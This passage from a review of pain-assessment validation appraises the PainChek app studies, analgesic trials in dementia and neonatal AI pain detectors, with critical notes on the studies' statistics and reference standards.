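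*Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* collected 165 sets of ratings from 75 intensive care patients who could put a number on their pain. A third of the patients gave a score of 4 or more, but only 18% of nurses did. The nurses' scores were within one point of the patient's 73% of the time, compared with 58% for a researcher's. The nurses may have been closer because they knew the patients better. This difference matters because a validation study may take its reference scores from a visiting researcher.

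Doctors' ratings can also understate the differences in pain between patients. In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, a study of 279 filmed patients, physicians' ratings rose by only 0.3 points for each extra point the patients reported. At that rate, a patient who reports 8 gets a rating only 1.5 points higher, on average, than one who reports 3. Random variation in the patients' own reports would explain some of this, but probably not all. Software trained on such ratings would learn to score severe pain as moderate, and would reproduce any tendency to underrate some groups of patients more than others.

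All these patients could speak, and some had probably told the staff how they felt. Observers have less information about patients who cannot speak, and may judge their pain less accurately.

The choice of rater may also affect which body signals appear to indicate pain. *Event-Aligned Analysis of Multi-Rater Pain Assessments Using Continuous Wearable Physiology* (Farahani, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 people having procedures for spinal pain in California. Each wore a wristband that recorded heart rate, skin temperature and electrodermal activity, the small changes in the skin's electrical properties that come with sweating. The patient, a nurse and a clinician each rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 several times during the procedure. The researchers counted any change of at least one point between two ratings by the same person as an event, and examined the 15 seconds of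 signals before each reported increase.

Patients, nurses and clinicians reported changes in pain about equally often, with a median of four per patient, but they disagreed about when pain had changed and by how much. Patients and clinicians differed most. Sweating and heart rate had typically been rising before clinicians reported an increase in pain, while heart rate had typically been falling before patients reported one. The nurses' pattern was generally in between.

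A developer who trained a model on the clinicians' ratings would therefore teach it that a rising heart rate signals pain, and one who used the patients' ratings might teach it the reverse. The difference may arise because clinicians raise their ratings when they notice signs of arousal or know that a painful step is coming. But only 12 people in each group of raters contributed any events, and Farahani and colleagues did not formally test the differences. Anticipation, movement or the timing of drugs could have produced them. Because each procedure had only three to six ratings, the pain may also have risen minutes before anyone recorded it, so the 15-second window may often have missed the rise. The disagreement between raters is the firmer result, and it is consistent with the larger studies.

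### Painful procedures and patients who can speak

Researchers can check a pain score against an event such as a heel prick or being turned in bed, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They know when the event happened, so they can compare the score before, during and after it. If the score doesn't change, the tool probably misses acute pain in those patients.

A score that does rise is harder to interpret. Researchers can infer from the timing of the procedure when nociception probably occurred, but not how much the patient felt. Being touched, moved or frightened can also change the face and quicken the pulse. Prkachin and Hammal note that signals such as sweating and heart-rate variability can be too responsive or not responsive enough to distinguish levels of pain, and can vary with fear. Comparing the score with one taken during harmless handling, such as a wash without a turn,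 helps separate pain from disturbance. Checking scores against a procedure is of little use for an ache like the one in Victor's shoulder, which may have no clear beginning.

Researchers can get self-reports by testing on patients who can speak, as Tarkhan and colleagues did in their recovery room, but they then have to assume that nonverbal patients show pain in the same way. There is some reason to doubt this for patients with dementia, who often also have depression, delirium or impaired movement. Stanciu and colleagues warn that all of these can overlap with the behaviour that observers count as pain.

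### Pain relief as a test

Jenny Abbey's advice to score a patient again after giving a painkiller suggests another check. If the patient's agitation comes from pain, effective pain relief should reduce it, and a good pain score should fall too. Only this substitute tests whether treating suspected pain helps the patient.

*Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (Husebo, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) tested this in 352 residents of 18 nursing homes in western Norway, all with moderate to severe dementia and marked agitation. The researchers randomised 60 nursing home units rather than individuals, because staff trained to treat pain in some residents would probably treat it in others on the same unit. In 33 units, 175 residents received stepwise pain treatment for eight weeks. Most started on regular paracetamol, up to 3 grams a day. Those who already took painkillers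 or had trouble swallowing could receive low-dose morphine, a buprenorphine patch or pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. The other 177 residents received usual care.

After eight weeks, agitation had fallen by 7.0 points more in the treated units than in the others (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 10.3) on a scale from 29 to 203, a difference that Husebo and colleagues put at 17%. Pain fell by 1.3 points more on MOBID-2, a 0 to 10 scale that carers complete partly while guiding the resident through movements. When the treatment stopped, agitation worsened again over the next four weeks. Sedation does not seem to explain the result, since about two-thirds of the treated residents were on paracetamol, and neither mental function nor daily activities declined relative to the control group.

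At the start, only 57% of the residents had a pain score of 3 or more, the level that counts as clinically relevant. The group as a whole improved, which suggests that some agitation in dementia is unrecognised pain. This possibility is one of the best reasons to want a better pain score, because antipsychotics, the usual drugs for agitation, raise the risk of stroke and death.

But the control group received no placebo. The researchers tried to keep carers and assessors from knowing which units had the treatment, but concede that this is difficult in a nursing home. Some symptoms improved in the control units too, perhaps because staff had extra training and knew they were in a study. The 17% advantage is close to the best of three results for the antipsychotic risperidone (3%, 13% and 18%), but those trials compared the drug with a placebo, which is a harder test. Responding to the trial,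 the palliative care doctor Claud Regnard warned, according to Bonifer in *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, that painkillers should come at the end of the search for the causes of agitation, since opioids carry risks such as constipation.

### What happened with a placebo

Several of the same researchers later ran DEP.PAIN.DEM, a double-blind trial in 47 Norwegian nursing homes, and reported it in *Efficacy and Safety of Analgesic Treatment for Depression* (Erdal, Flo and colleagues, 2018). They gave 162 residents with dementia and depression paracetamol tablets, a buprenorphine patch or an identical placebo for 13 weeks, expecting pain relief to lift depression. On a 38-point depression scale, the placebo group improved by 3.30 points and the treated group by 0.66. The two groups' pain scores changed by almost the same amount, and the 0.19-point difference could easily be due to chance.

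Paracetamol reduced pain by 1.11 points more than placebo between weeks 6 and 13, though its advantage over the whole trial was not statistically significant. Buprenorphine showed no benefit for pain, and 23 of the 44 residents who received it left the trial because of side effects, deterioration or death.

Pain scores tended to fall in every group during the first six weeks, including the placebo group, which matters to anyone using treatment to test a score. Erdal and colleagues suspect observer bias. A resident with severe dementia may not expect a pill to work, but the carer who fills in the form may. Symptoms that are unusually bad when someone joins a trial also tend to ease on their own. So if a carer gives Victor a tablet and his Abbey total drops from 9 to 5, the drop is weak evidence that he was in pain.

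Side effects can also distort scores. Buprenorphine can cause drowsiness, anxiety and loss of appetite, which a depression scale may count as depression. Drowsiness may also lower a pain score without relieving pain, because a drowsy resident groans and fidgets less. MDedge reports that residents' daytime activity fell by 21.4% on the second day of active treatment with buprenorphine. *Long-Term Pain Treatment Did Not Improve Sleep in Nursing Home Patients*, an analysis of sleep in DEP.PAIN.DEM, found no overall benefit from pain treatment after 13 weeks. In one unplanned comparison, residents on buprenorphine slept over an hour longer than before, which could reflect comfort or sedation, while those on paracetamol slept slightly less.

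In a Dutch trial that avoided opioids, *Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, van Dam, Achterberg and colleagues (2020) gave 95 residents with advanced dementia six weeks of paracetamol and six weeks of placebo, in random order with a week's break between them. They added quinine to the placebo to match paracetamol's bitter taste. Average pain did not change on paracetamol and fell by 0.2 points on placebo, and there was no difference in discomfort, quality of life or behaviour either. Quality of life rose by 3.8 points out of 100 in the first period and fell by 1.0 in the second, whichever treatment came first. Without a placebo, researchers who looked only at the first six weeks might have attributed this rise to paracetamol.

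Neither trial is similar enough to the 2011 Norwegian trial to refute it. DEP.PAIN.DEM selected residents for depression and excluded those with severe pain. The Dutch trial selected residents for low quality of life and excluded anyone on regular pain treatment, and only about a third of its participants had clinically relevant pain at the start. Painkillers can do little for people who are not in pain, so agitated residents may still benefit, as the Norwegian trial found. But that trial's 7-point estimate probably includes some effect of extra attention and expectation.

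A trial like these may find no effect because the residents were not in pain, because the drug did not suit their pain, or because the scale failed to register relief. A more direct test of a device would enrol only residents whom the device flags and a carer does not, like the 250 supposed false alarms in the example above. If those residents did better on a painkiller than on a placebo, on a measure that neither score includes, the device would be detecting pain that the carer misses, which its agreement with the carer can never show.

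### Whether a device can replace self-report

Stuart Derbyshire, who studies pain at the National University of Singapore, said in MIT Technology Review in October 2025 that no device can replace self-report. A strong argument for this view is that researchers regard a lowered brow or a burst of sweating as a sign of pain only because it tends to occur when people say they hurt. If a patient reports severe pain and a device gives a score of zero, there is no independent basis for trusting the score over the patient's report.

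Prkachin and Hammal accept that pain is subjective but argue that speech is behaviour too, and that every method, including self-report, involves inferring an experience from something observable. Self-reports also have flaws. In one of their studies, people with a hand in ice-cold water marked their pain as the worst imaginable, then chose words for it that implied much less. In other experiments, people rated electric shocks as less painful after watching someone else tolerate them. Men usually report less pain than women, perhaps because they feel less or have learned not to complain.

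These findings show that a patient's own pain rating can mislead, but not that a camera-based score is better. Researchers found the inconsistency in the ice-water study only by asking people twice. They also can't easily tell whether watching a tolerant person changed the pain people felt or the pain they reported.

The best reply to Derbyshire is that, even if self-report remains the standard, Victor's alternative to a device is a hurried carer's judgment, so the device needs to be better than that judgment or to improve it. This reply does not apply to patients who can still point, blink or nod. A device that scored faces would have been a poor substitute for the screen used by the ventilated patients in the eye-tracking study.

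## Dementia care: agreement with nurses' scales and effects on treatment

Most of the evidence on whether software can judge pain in dementia better than a hurried carer concerns an app called PainChek. Researchers have repeatedly compared it with the scales nurses already use, but they have seldom followed residents to find out whether using it reduced their pain.

### The first comparisons with the Abbey scale

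PainChek began as ePAT, a research project at Curtin University in Perth. In an early test, Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2017), in *Pain Assessment in Dementia*, studied 40 care-home residents with moderate to severe dementia and a history of painful conditions. They scored residents with both the app and the Abbey scale, either at rest or just after moving, and collected 353 pairs of scores. The correlation was 0.882. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings fall in neighbouring categories, was 0.74.

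The published confidence interval for the correlation, 0.857 to 0.903, is what the standard formula gives for 353 different people. But each resident supplied about nine pairs of scores, and repeated scores from one person tend to be similar. With a single pair from each of 40 people, the interval would be about 0.79 to 0.94, and the true uncertainty lies between the two. Even 0.79 is a strong correlation, so the two tools clearly agreed, as expected of checklists that share so many signs. Atee and colleagues disclosed that three of the four authors held shares in the company commercialising the app, worked for it and had applied for patents on the invention.

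Hoti, Atee and Hughes (2018), in *Clinimetric properties of the electronic Pain Assessment Tool (ePAT) for aged-care residents*, analysed 400 paired assessments of 34 residents in two Perth homes. The Abbey scale indicated pain in 307 assessments, and ePAT did so in 295 of them, a sensitivity of 96.1%. ePAT also indicated no pain in 85 of the other 93, a specificity of 91.4%.

The conditions of the Perth study made agreement more likely. The raters could consult the residents' full medical histories, and the researchers excluded anyone who was unwell or could not show normal facial expressions. All the assessments took place between 1 and 4 pm, so none covered the morning round of washing and dressing.

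Pain was also much more common in the Perth study than in everyday use. With the Abbey scale indicating pain in 77% of assessments, only 8 of the app's 303 positive results were false by that standard, or about 1 in 38. In the routine Australian assessments from 2022, the app found pain only a quarter of the time. If the Abbey scale also found pain in 250 of 1,000 assessments, an app with the Perth error rates would flag 240 of those and 65 of the other 750, so about one in five of its positive results would be false.

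The first British test was smaller. In *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), one nurse scored 22 residents of a care home on the Abbey scale while a researcher used the app. Across 302 pairs of scores, the correlation was 0.82 and kappa was 0.72. The nurse had worked in the home for six years and knew the residents well, which makes her scores a better standard than most, but with only one nurse the study could not show how the app compares with nurses in general. The study excluded people with Parkinson's disease and those who could not move their faces normally, including some stroke survivors.

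The two scales may also classify the same residents differently. At rest, residents averaged 3.18 on the Abbey scale, just inside the "mild pain" band, but 5.91 on PainChek, which is "no pain".

Brett and Severn reviewed the app in about 2023 for a Canadian series on new health technologies. The validation studies up to then were all small, and each was either funded by the company or conducted by its own people. They all used the Abbey scale as the standard, and none examined whether the app improved pain management.

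### An independent test in two London hospitals

Sampson and colleagues, who work for British universities and hospitals, tested PainChek on 63 patients with dementia on six hospital wards. They compared its scores with those from the Abbey scale and a second standard, PAINAD. At rest, PainChek scores had a correlation of 0.76 with Abbey scores and 0.53 with PAINAD scores. The correlation with PAINAD was 0.79 after the patient had moved, for instance from bed to chair. The researchers concluded that the app was valid and reliable but needed further work before hospitals adopt it.

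But the tools differed widely in how many patients they rated as being in pain, which a correlation cannot show. At rest, 43% of patients were rated as in pain on the Abbey scale and 40% on PAINAD, whereas only 14% of PainChek assessments reached "mild" or higher. After movement, the figures were 51% for PAINAD and 33% for PainChek.

PainChek and the Abbey scale put 60% of patients at rest in the same category, which Sampson and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. But "no pain" results were so common on both tools that random ratings in the same proportions would match about 53% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.15. The correlation may also be inflated, because one rater completed the Abbey scale, PAINAD and one of the two PainChek assessments for each patient.

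Hospital staff often don't know how a patient behaved last week, so they may have left some of PainChek's checklist items unticked, which would have lowered its totals. When Sampson and colleagues removed the six items that depend on such knowledge, two people using the app agreed better with each other, and its correlation with the other scales barely changed. A hospital could reasonably use a shorter version, but that version would need a new cut-off.

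The Abbey scale may also overestimate pain, since a severe pressure sore alone can raise a comfortable patient's score to the threshold for "mild" pain. Self-reports might have shown which tool was more accurate, but Sampson and colleagues considered them impossible in this group. Yet 24 of the 62 patients with a dementia rating had very mild or mild dementia, and some of them could probably have answered a simple question about pain.

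### The American nursing home study

The largest validation study took place in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the app onto the American market on the basis of this study, according to Gray in *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience*, a notice from the contractor that managed the study. In its October 2025 order, the FDA created a new category for the app, "Pain assessment software in non-communicative adults".

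*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 103 nursing home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, at rest and after movement. One used PainChek and the other the Abbey scale, and neither knew the other's result. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *PainChek® US Validation Nursing Home Study*, describes a plan to repeat the assessments weekly, up to ten times per resident.

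The main results come in two sets:

| Category | Agreement with the Abbey rater | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.7% | 75.5% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 38.3% |

When the Abbey rater recorded mild pain, the app also gave "mild" 69.1% of the time, a figure usually called agreement. Predictive value usually means the reverse, how often the Abbey rater had recorded mild pain when the app gave "mild", and it was 89%.

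Read this way, the "no pain" row matters most for a resident's care. The Abbey rater had recorded some pain in about a quarter of the cases that the app labelled "no pain". This can happen even though the app matched 92.7% of the Abbey rater's "no pain" ratings. In a simplified example, the Abbey rater calls 500 assessments "no pain" and 500 "mild", and the app agrees with about 464 of the first group and 346 of the second. If the app labels 150 of the remaining mild cases "no pain", it gives that label 614 times, and the Abbey rater agrees in 464 of those cases, or 75.6%.

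In these figures, as in the London results, PainChek tends to give "no pain" where the Abbey scale gives "mild". Mak and colleagues had set targets for agreement in advance, and "mild" was the only category to miss its target. The difference may matter little in most of these cases. But if a resident's mild pain at rest becomes severe during washing, staff could miss the early warning.

The low predictive value for severe pain means that the Abbey rater confirmed fewer than four in ten of the app's "severe" results. Mak and colleagues attribute this to the small number of severe assessments, and rarity does lower predictive value. For example, if the Abbey rater recorded severe pain six times and the app matched five, agreement would be 83.3%. Just eight more "severe" results, from residents whom the Abbey rater placed lower, would reduce the predictive value to 38.5%. So a "severe" result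 is a good reason to look at the resident again, but a poor reason by itself to start a strong opioid.

Test-retest reliability measures how similar a resident's scores are on repeated assessment, with 1 meaning identical scores. It was 0.73 for PainChek (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.81) and 0.59 for the Abbey scale (0.44 to 0.71). The intervals overlap, so PainChek's advantage is uncertain. Smith and Harvey found somewhat higher values for the Abbey scale, 0.66 to 0.68, when the same rater used it twice.

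Consistent pain scores also aren't always better. Pain varies, so a scale that followed it closely would give scores that vary more from week to week. On PainChek, a resident may get the same points every week for a painful medical condition and for confusion, which makes repeated scores more alike whether or not their pain has changed.

PainChek sponsored the study, and two of the five authors work for the company. It also trained the raters for both its app and the Abbey scale. Consistent training is good practice, but raters who learned both tools from the same trainer may agree more than staff in an ordinary home would. The study excluded residents who could not fully move their faces, for example because of facial palsy, so Victor could not have taken part if his stroke had weakened one side of his face as well as his arm.

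### Cameras and sensors that work without a carer

PainChek produces a score only when a carer starts an assessment. Researchers in Regina and Toronto are developing a camera system that would monitor residents' faces while they are in their rooms and alert staff to signs of pain. According to Brett and Severn, its computer model estimates pain from the face alone. The researchers trained and tested it on two video collections, which included healthy young adults and older people with dementia.

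Such a system might notice Victor grimacing as he turned over at three in the morning, when nobody would have opened an app. It would also avoid much of the variation between carers, because nobody fills in a checklist. But without the checklist, it would have no other signs of pain to use when his face was still, turned to the wall or under a blanket. Accuracy on video collections is also weak evidence of how often a camera in a real bedroom would call a nurse to someone who was comfortable. To find out, researchers would need to install the system in bedrooms and check residents both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't.

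Patrascu and colleagues favour digital phenotyping, a broader approach that uses everyday sensor data to track patterns of health and behaviour such as sleep and movement. It could be useful in dementia care because it can compare residents' data with their own earlier data, day and night, before and after treatment. If a resident slept badly for a week after months of good nights, a carer would have a reason to examine them.

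A bad night could also come from a bladder infection, a noisy corridor or a change in his medicines, so the sensor can prompt an assessment but not replace one. Patrascu and colleagues present sensor-based measurement as promising but still needing validation in people with dementia.

### What happened when care homes adopted the app

A more accurate score relieves pain only if someone acts on it. A carer has to report the result, a nurse or doctor has to look for a cause and choose a treatment, and the treatment has to work. The validation studies don't test any of these steps.

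Australia is the largest source of evidence on the remaining questions. Its government gave PainChek a $5 million grant in 2019 for a national roll-out. According to PainChek's *Pain Assessment Guidelines and Frameworks*, 58% of the country's residential aged care facilities took part, and staff made about 1.4 million assessments. The consulting firm KPMG evaluated the roll-out using PainChek's data, a sample of facilities and surveys of providers.

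In its summary of the evaluation, the company reports that pain scores fell over time in participating facilities and presents this as a sign that the app reduced pain. The evaluation had no comparison homes, so the scores could have fallen for other reasons. In the first months, staff might open the app mainly when a resident seemed to be in pain. Twenty such assessments might average 10 points. If the home then adds 80 routine checks of residents who seem well, averaging 3 points, the overall average drops to 4.4 even though nobody's pain has changed.

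*Pain assessment and management in care homes*, a review of earlier research, describes the opposite pattern. The share of residents recorded as having pain appeared to rise when homes began using assessment tools, because staff asked about pain more often. Staff also treated pain more. A successful roll-out could therefore raise or lower recorded pain, depending on whom staff assess and when.

KPMG also found that staff followed up 78% of pain assessments within 24 hours, and that the second score was generally lower. Prompt follow-up is good practice and probably an achievement. The lower second score is weaker evidence of benefit, since staff tend to assess residents at their worst moments and scores fell even among people taking a placebo in the Norwegian depression trial.

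The most plausible benefit of the roll-out may come from moving pain assessment to the bedside and training thousands of carers to recognise pain, which could help residents even without facial analysis. PainChek's account of an earlier review says that staff had often assessed pain back at the nurses' station, in bulk and from memory. To measure what the app adds, researchers would have to compare it with a paper scale that equally well-trained staff used at the bedside.

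### What staff report

In the KPMG survey, 85% of respondents reported benefits from the app, such as greater confidence in identifying pain, and 83% said that sharing results had led to changes in treatment. Staff can readily tell whether a tool is convenient and whether a doctor changed a prescription after seeing a score, but they have more difficulty judging whether the score was right, because the resident cannot tell them.

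Nyangu, Dunham and colleagues approached 50 experienced users for a smaller Scottish survey, *Care professionals' perceptions of the use of PainChek®* (2025), and 28 replied. Of these, 82% considered the app effective and 68% thought it gave accurate information that improved decisions. But 32% agreed that it had problems that could affect patient care, and 18% disagreed that it was user-friendly and easy to fit into everyday work. The people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic about the app, or just busier.

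Just under four-fifths of the Scottish respondents thought the app could reduce the chance of pain going unnoticed, and the same share thought it could reduce the amount of pain medication needed. These aims could conflict, but a home could achieve both if staff found the residents who needed treatment and stopped treating those who did not. NHS England reports one case in which a home in Uttoxeter found that it was giving a resident unnecessary pain relief, and the resident remained free of pain on a lower dose.

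KPMG's case studies show how a pain score can change treatment. In one, from PainChek's *Francesca Glamorgan at St Marys Villa Residential Aged Care*, a resident arrived from hospital agitated and aggressive after an injury, and the app indicated severe pain. The doctor increased the resident's psychotropic medicine (which acts on mood or behaviour) and added a painkiller, but the combination left the resident extremely drowsy. When the doctor stopped the painkiller, the agitation returned. The doctor then stopped the psychotropic medicine instead and concentrated on pain, and staff described the resident as a "different person".

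This is better evidence than a single improvement, because the agitation came back when the painkiller stopped. But the painkiller may have calmed the resident by causing drowsiness rather than by relieving pain. Drowsiness could also explain two of the other cases, in which staff saw less aggression or fewer incidents after the resident started an opioid patch. In another, a man who had called out and wandered since his admission improved on paracetamol, which is unlikely to have sedated him. The evaluators chose these cases to illustrate benefits, so the cases cannot show how often a score led to the wrong treatment.

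### Results from English care providers

Orchard Care Homes, an English provider, adopted PainChek in 2021 because it suspected that doctors were prescribing antipsychotics to residents whose distress came from pain. Its director of quality was Cheryl Baird, the former nurse who called Abbey scoring a tick-box exercise. In a case study it submitted to England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), Orchard reports a 10% fall in antipsychotic use across its 23 homes, more available pain relief, and fewer safeguarding referrals arising from conflict. CQC states that publishing the account is not an endorsement.

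The fall in antipsychotic use may well be real, but Orchard changed much more than its software. Its head of dementia worked in the first home for several months, staff had extra training, and the provider introduced plans for distressed residents under which staff considered pain first. Any of these changes could reduce prescribing by itself. The account omits the starting level of antipsychotic use and the period over which it fell, and it doesn't compare Orchard with other providers, so a reader can't tell how much use would have fallen without the software.

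The University of Hertfordshire evaluated a publicly funded project that introduced PainChek and robotic companion animals called Robopets in care homes and home care around Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes. NIHR ARC East of England's *Evaluation of PainChek and Robopets in Bedfordshire, Luton, and Milton Keynes* describes the main analysis as a before-and-after comparison of outcomes such as pain, prescribing and hospital admissions. The key findings followed a final workshop in February 2026. They concern adoption and include no figures for these outcomes.

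Some providers made the technology part of everyday care and reported clear benefits, but others did not make it routine. Some providers had good experiences and still did not commit to the technology, and the evaluators doubt that use will last once the funding ends. They found that success depended on conditions such as strong leadership, staff culture and digital readiness, which were harder to establish in short pilots with targets. Because the findings cover both technologies together, they do not show whether PainChek was easier or harder to keep using than a robotic cat.

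A pilot of this kind can still produce a useful negative result. If homes that get the software, training and outside support for free struggle to keep using the software, homes that have to pay for all three will probably struggle more.

### The missing controlled trial

No published randomised trial appears to have compared pain, painkiller use or antipsychotic use between residents assessed with PainChek and residents assessed without it. The Norwegian and Dutch trials tested painkillers, so they can show whether treatment helps certain residents, but not whether an app helps staff choose the right residents to treat.

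Two Australian trials were under way when Brett and Severn wrote. One had recruited 45 people with dementia to test whether homes could feasibly combine PainChek with a social robot. Because the trial was small and tested the app and robot together, it could show little about the app's own effect on pain. The other was to recruit about 200 patients on geriatric hospital wards and record their length of stay, painkiller use, falls and delirium. It used PainChek Universal, a version that adds a 0 to 10 scale for people who can report their pain.

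Without trial results, estimates of benefit rest on assumptions. Brett and Severn describe an Australian analysis that valued the health benefits of the PainChek app at $1.4 billion over ten years. It assumed that the app would reduce disability by 5% in people with dementia and moderate pain, but a trial would be needed to establish that effect.

### What fewer sedatives can mean

Providers often cite falling antipsychotic use as evidence that pain care has improved. The best argument for this, which resembles Orchard's theory, is that residents who are agitated because they are in pain no longer need antipsychotics once a doctor treats the pain. This is plausible because stepwise pain treatment reduced agitation in the 2011 Norwegian trial.

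Antipsychotic use can also fall without better pain relief. A doctor may withdraw a drug that was not helping, which spares the resident its risks but leaves his pain unchanged. A home may cut prescribing because inspectors monitor it. Or a doctor may replace an antipsychotic with an opioid that sedates the resident just as much. Some antipsychotics are also prescribed for hallucinations or delusions. Before their own analysis in *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*, Habiger, Flo and colleagues (2016) considered it unclear whether treating pain affects these symptoms.

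Opioid prescriptions can also fall with little change in pain scores. *The OptimaMed intervention to reduce medication burden in nursing home residents* compared homes that tried to reduce unnecessary medicines with homes that did not. In the comparison homes, regular opioid prescriptions fell from 0.78 to 0.41 per resident, but average pain hardly changed (4.06 to 4.34 on a 60-point scale). In the homes with the programme, opioid use stayed level and agitation fell by 3.2 points on a scale from 29 to 203. The opioid figures alone would not have shown which residents were more comfortable.

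Sedation also affects PainChek scores, which makes them harder to interpret for a home that tracks them alongside its prescribing. Hoti and colleagues identified 11 of the app's 42 items as behaviours that add to carers' burden, including restlessness, aggression, screaming and resisting care. Residents with "no pain" results averaged 0.6 of these behaviours, and those with "severe" results averaged 5.3. An antipsychotic that quietens a resident can lower the score by several points while the pain continues. If the doctor then stops the drug, the behaviours may return and raise the score, so the home's pain figures could worsen even though its treatment had improved.

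The same items affect treatment, because a high score is a reason to give a painkiller. This helps residents whose agitation comes from pain, who are often mistakenly given antipsychotics. But a resident who is agitated because of fear or boredom may be given an opioid instead of an antipsychotic when neither is needed.

A low score can do harm too. According to PainChek's summary of the KPMG evaluation, staff may use the app to rule out pain before giving a psychotropic medicine to a resident with challenging behaviour. Checking for pain first is right, but in the London and American studies nurses' scales often indicated pain when the app reported "no pain". If Victor lies awake moaning, restless and distressed, and the camera detects one facial sign, a carer who also ticks altered sleep and a painful medical condition will get a total of 6, which the app reports as "no pain". The carer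 may then feel justified in sedating him.

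## Newborns: faces, cries and brain recordings

Relatives who knew Victor before his stroke may remember how he behaved when something hurt, but nobody has such memories of a newborn. Newborns have never described pain and won't remember it well enough to describe it later, so researchers can never check a score against self-report. They also can't test the software on similar patients who can speak, because there are none.

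A newborn's signs of pain are also hard to interpret. Babies cry when they are hungry, cold or being handled. Their full cheeks and smooth foreheads crease differently from an adult's, and in hospital, tubes and tape often hide part of the face. *NeoLoc-68* (2026) reports that facial landmark software trained on adults does poorly on newborns in hospital, partly because babies in pain move suddenly and blur the picture. The paper's own detector, built for newborns, failed on 5.3% of the clinical test set, the lowest failure rate among the detectors compared.

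Premature babies may be too weak to show a response, or may respond to everything. *The fetal pain paradox* describes a 2019 study in which 69% of premature babies grimaced when a lance pierced the heel, and 24% grimaced at a sham lance that did not break the skin. Those under 33 weeks were more likely to grimace at both.

### Scoring a heel prick

The Neonatal Facial Coding System classifies babies' facial movements, roughly as FACS does for adults. A trained observer watches a recording and marks which of ten movements occur. A revised version keeps five: a bulging brow, squeezed eyes, a deepened furrow between nose and mouth, a mouth stretched sideways, and a taut tongue.

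Three of those movements are also in the Premature Infant Pain Profile-Revised (PIPP-R), a composite scale, which combines behaviour with body signals. It has seven items worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 21. A nurse watches the baby for 15 seconds before the prick and 30 seconds after it. Suppose she is scoring a baby born yesterday at 30 weeks:

| Item | What the nurse records | Score |
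|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises from 150 to 168 beats a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen in the blood | Falls from 95% to 91% | 1 |
| Brow bulge | Lasts 12 seconds | 2 |
| Eye squeeze | Lasts 8 seconds | 1 |
| Furrow beside the nose | Lasts 5 seconds | 1 |
| **Subtotal** | | **7** |
| Gestational age | 30 weeks | 2 |
| State before the prick | Awake and quiet | 1 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

A total of 7 to 12 usually counts as moderate pain. A full-term baby who was awake and active would score only 7 for the same reaction. The extra 3 points allow for the weaker responses of premature and quiet babies, but the nurse adds them only if the subtotal is above zero. This rule prevents a sleeping baby born before 28 weeks from scoring 6 when nothing has happened. But it also means that a baby too weak to react scores 0, even if the prick hurts a lot.

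### Software that watches the face

*First Investigation Into the Use of Deep Learning for Continuous Assessment* (Salekin, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first collections of newborn pain images, which holds 204 photographs of 26 babies. Researchers photographed the babies during a heel lance and during three harmless disturbances: a change of crib, a puff of air and rubbing of the skin. They labeled each photograph by the event, so every heel-lance photograph counted as pain regardless of the baby's expression.

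*Automated detection of pain levels using deep feature extraction* lists two results on these photographs. One model, trained and tested on images of the same babies, was right 100% of the time. Another, tested on a separate set of unseen images, was right 90.2% of the time. A model trained on images of a baby can learn that baby's features instead of general signs of pain, though the two models also differed in other ways.

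Salekin and colleagues at the University of South Florida filmed 45 newborns in a Tampa hospital. They recorded 36 around brief procedures such as heel lances, and nine before and up to three hours after major surgery. Nurses labeled the infants' pain using the NIPS scale for the procedures and the N-PASS scale for the surgery.

Pain from a heel lance starts at a known moment and soon fades, but pain after surgery rises and falls, can last for a week, and may barely show in an exhausted baby. The Florida model therefore had two parts. One network learned facial features from both groups of babies, and a second followed those features over a sequence of 32 images to estimate the nurse's N-PASS score. The researchers tested the model on each of the nine surgical babies in turn, after training it on the surgical recordings of the other eight.

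The model's estimates were off by 1.56 points on average, for scores that ranged from 0 to 7. The published distribution of scores implies that a program answering "4" every time would have been off by 2.24, so the model removed about 30% of that error. The first network did worse by itself. It rated single images whose correct score was either 0 or 1, and its average error for surgical babies was 0.42, compared with 0.50 for always answering 0.5. For procedural pain the error was 0.35, but the researchers split those images at random, so the same baby could be in both the training and test sets.

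A year earlier, the group's *Multi-Channel Neural Network for Assessing Neonatal Pain from Videos* (2019) had said that data from nine babies who had surgery was enough to evaluate a model but not to train one.

### Adding cries, movement and pulse

A baby whose face is hidden can still cry or kick, so it makes sense to combine signals. *On AI Approaches for Promoting Maternal and Neonatal Health* describes early work by the Florida group in which accuracy rose from 88% with the face alone to 95% with a majority vote that also included body movements and vital signs. A 2021 model that combined face, body and crying classified postoperative pain correctly 79% of the time, about six points better on average than models using one signal. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment of Postoperative Pain*, that work used data from 45 newborns and the same two nurse scales.

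Some of the improvement may come from overlap with the labels, since N-PASS itself counts facial expression, crying and vital signs.

The newest signal is the baby's pulse, measured without contact by a camera that records the very slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* (Dhamaniya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 20-second videos of 49 babies, one to three days old, filmed during a heel lance, harmless disturbances or rest. The software selected the steadiest patches of forehead, extracted a pulse signal from them and classified each video as pain or no pain. The event again determined which label counted as correct.

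The headline accuracy of 94.1% means 16 correct out of 17 test videos. It fell to 76.5% with slightly longer video segments and 82.4% with slightly shorter ones, so the result depends heavily on segment length. The training, validation and test sets contain 158, 17 and 17 videos, a total of 192, but the collection has only 175. Some videos must therefore appear more than once, even though, according to the paper, no baby appears in more than one set.

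In a second, more convincing test, Dhamaniya and colleagues evaluated the method on each of 34 babies in turn after training it on the others. It reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for always answering "no pain", which suggests the signal contains useful information. However, the method discards any pulse above 175 beats a minute, and a baby in severe pain could exceed that rate.

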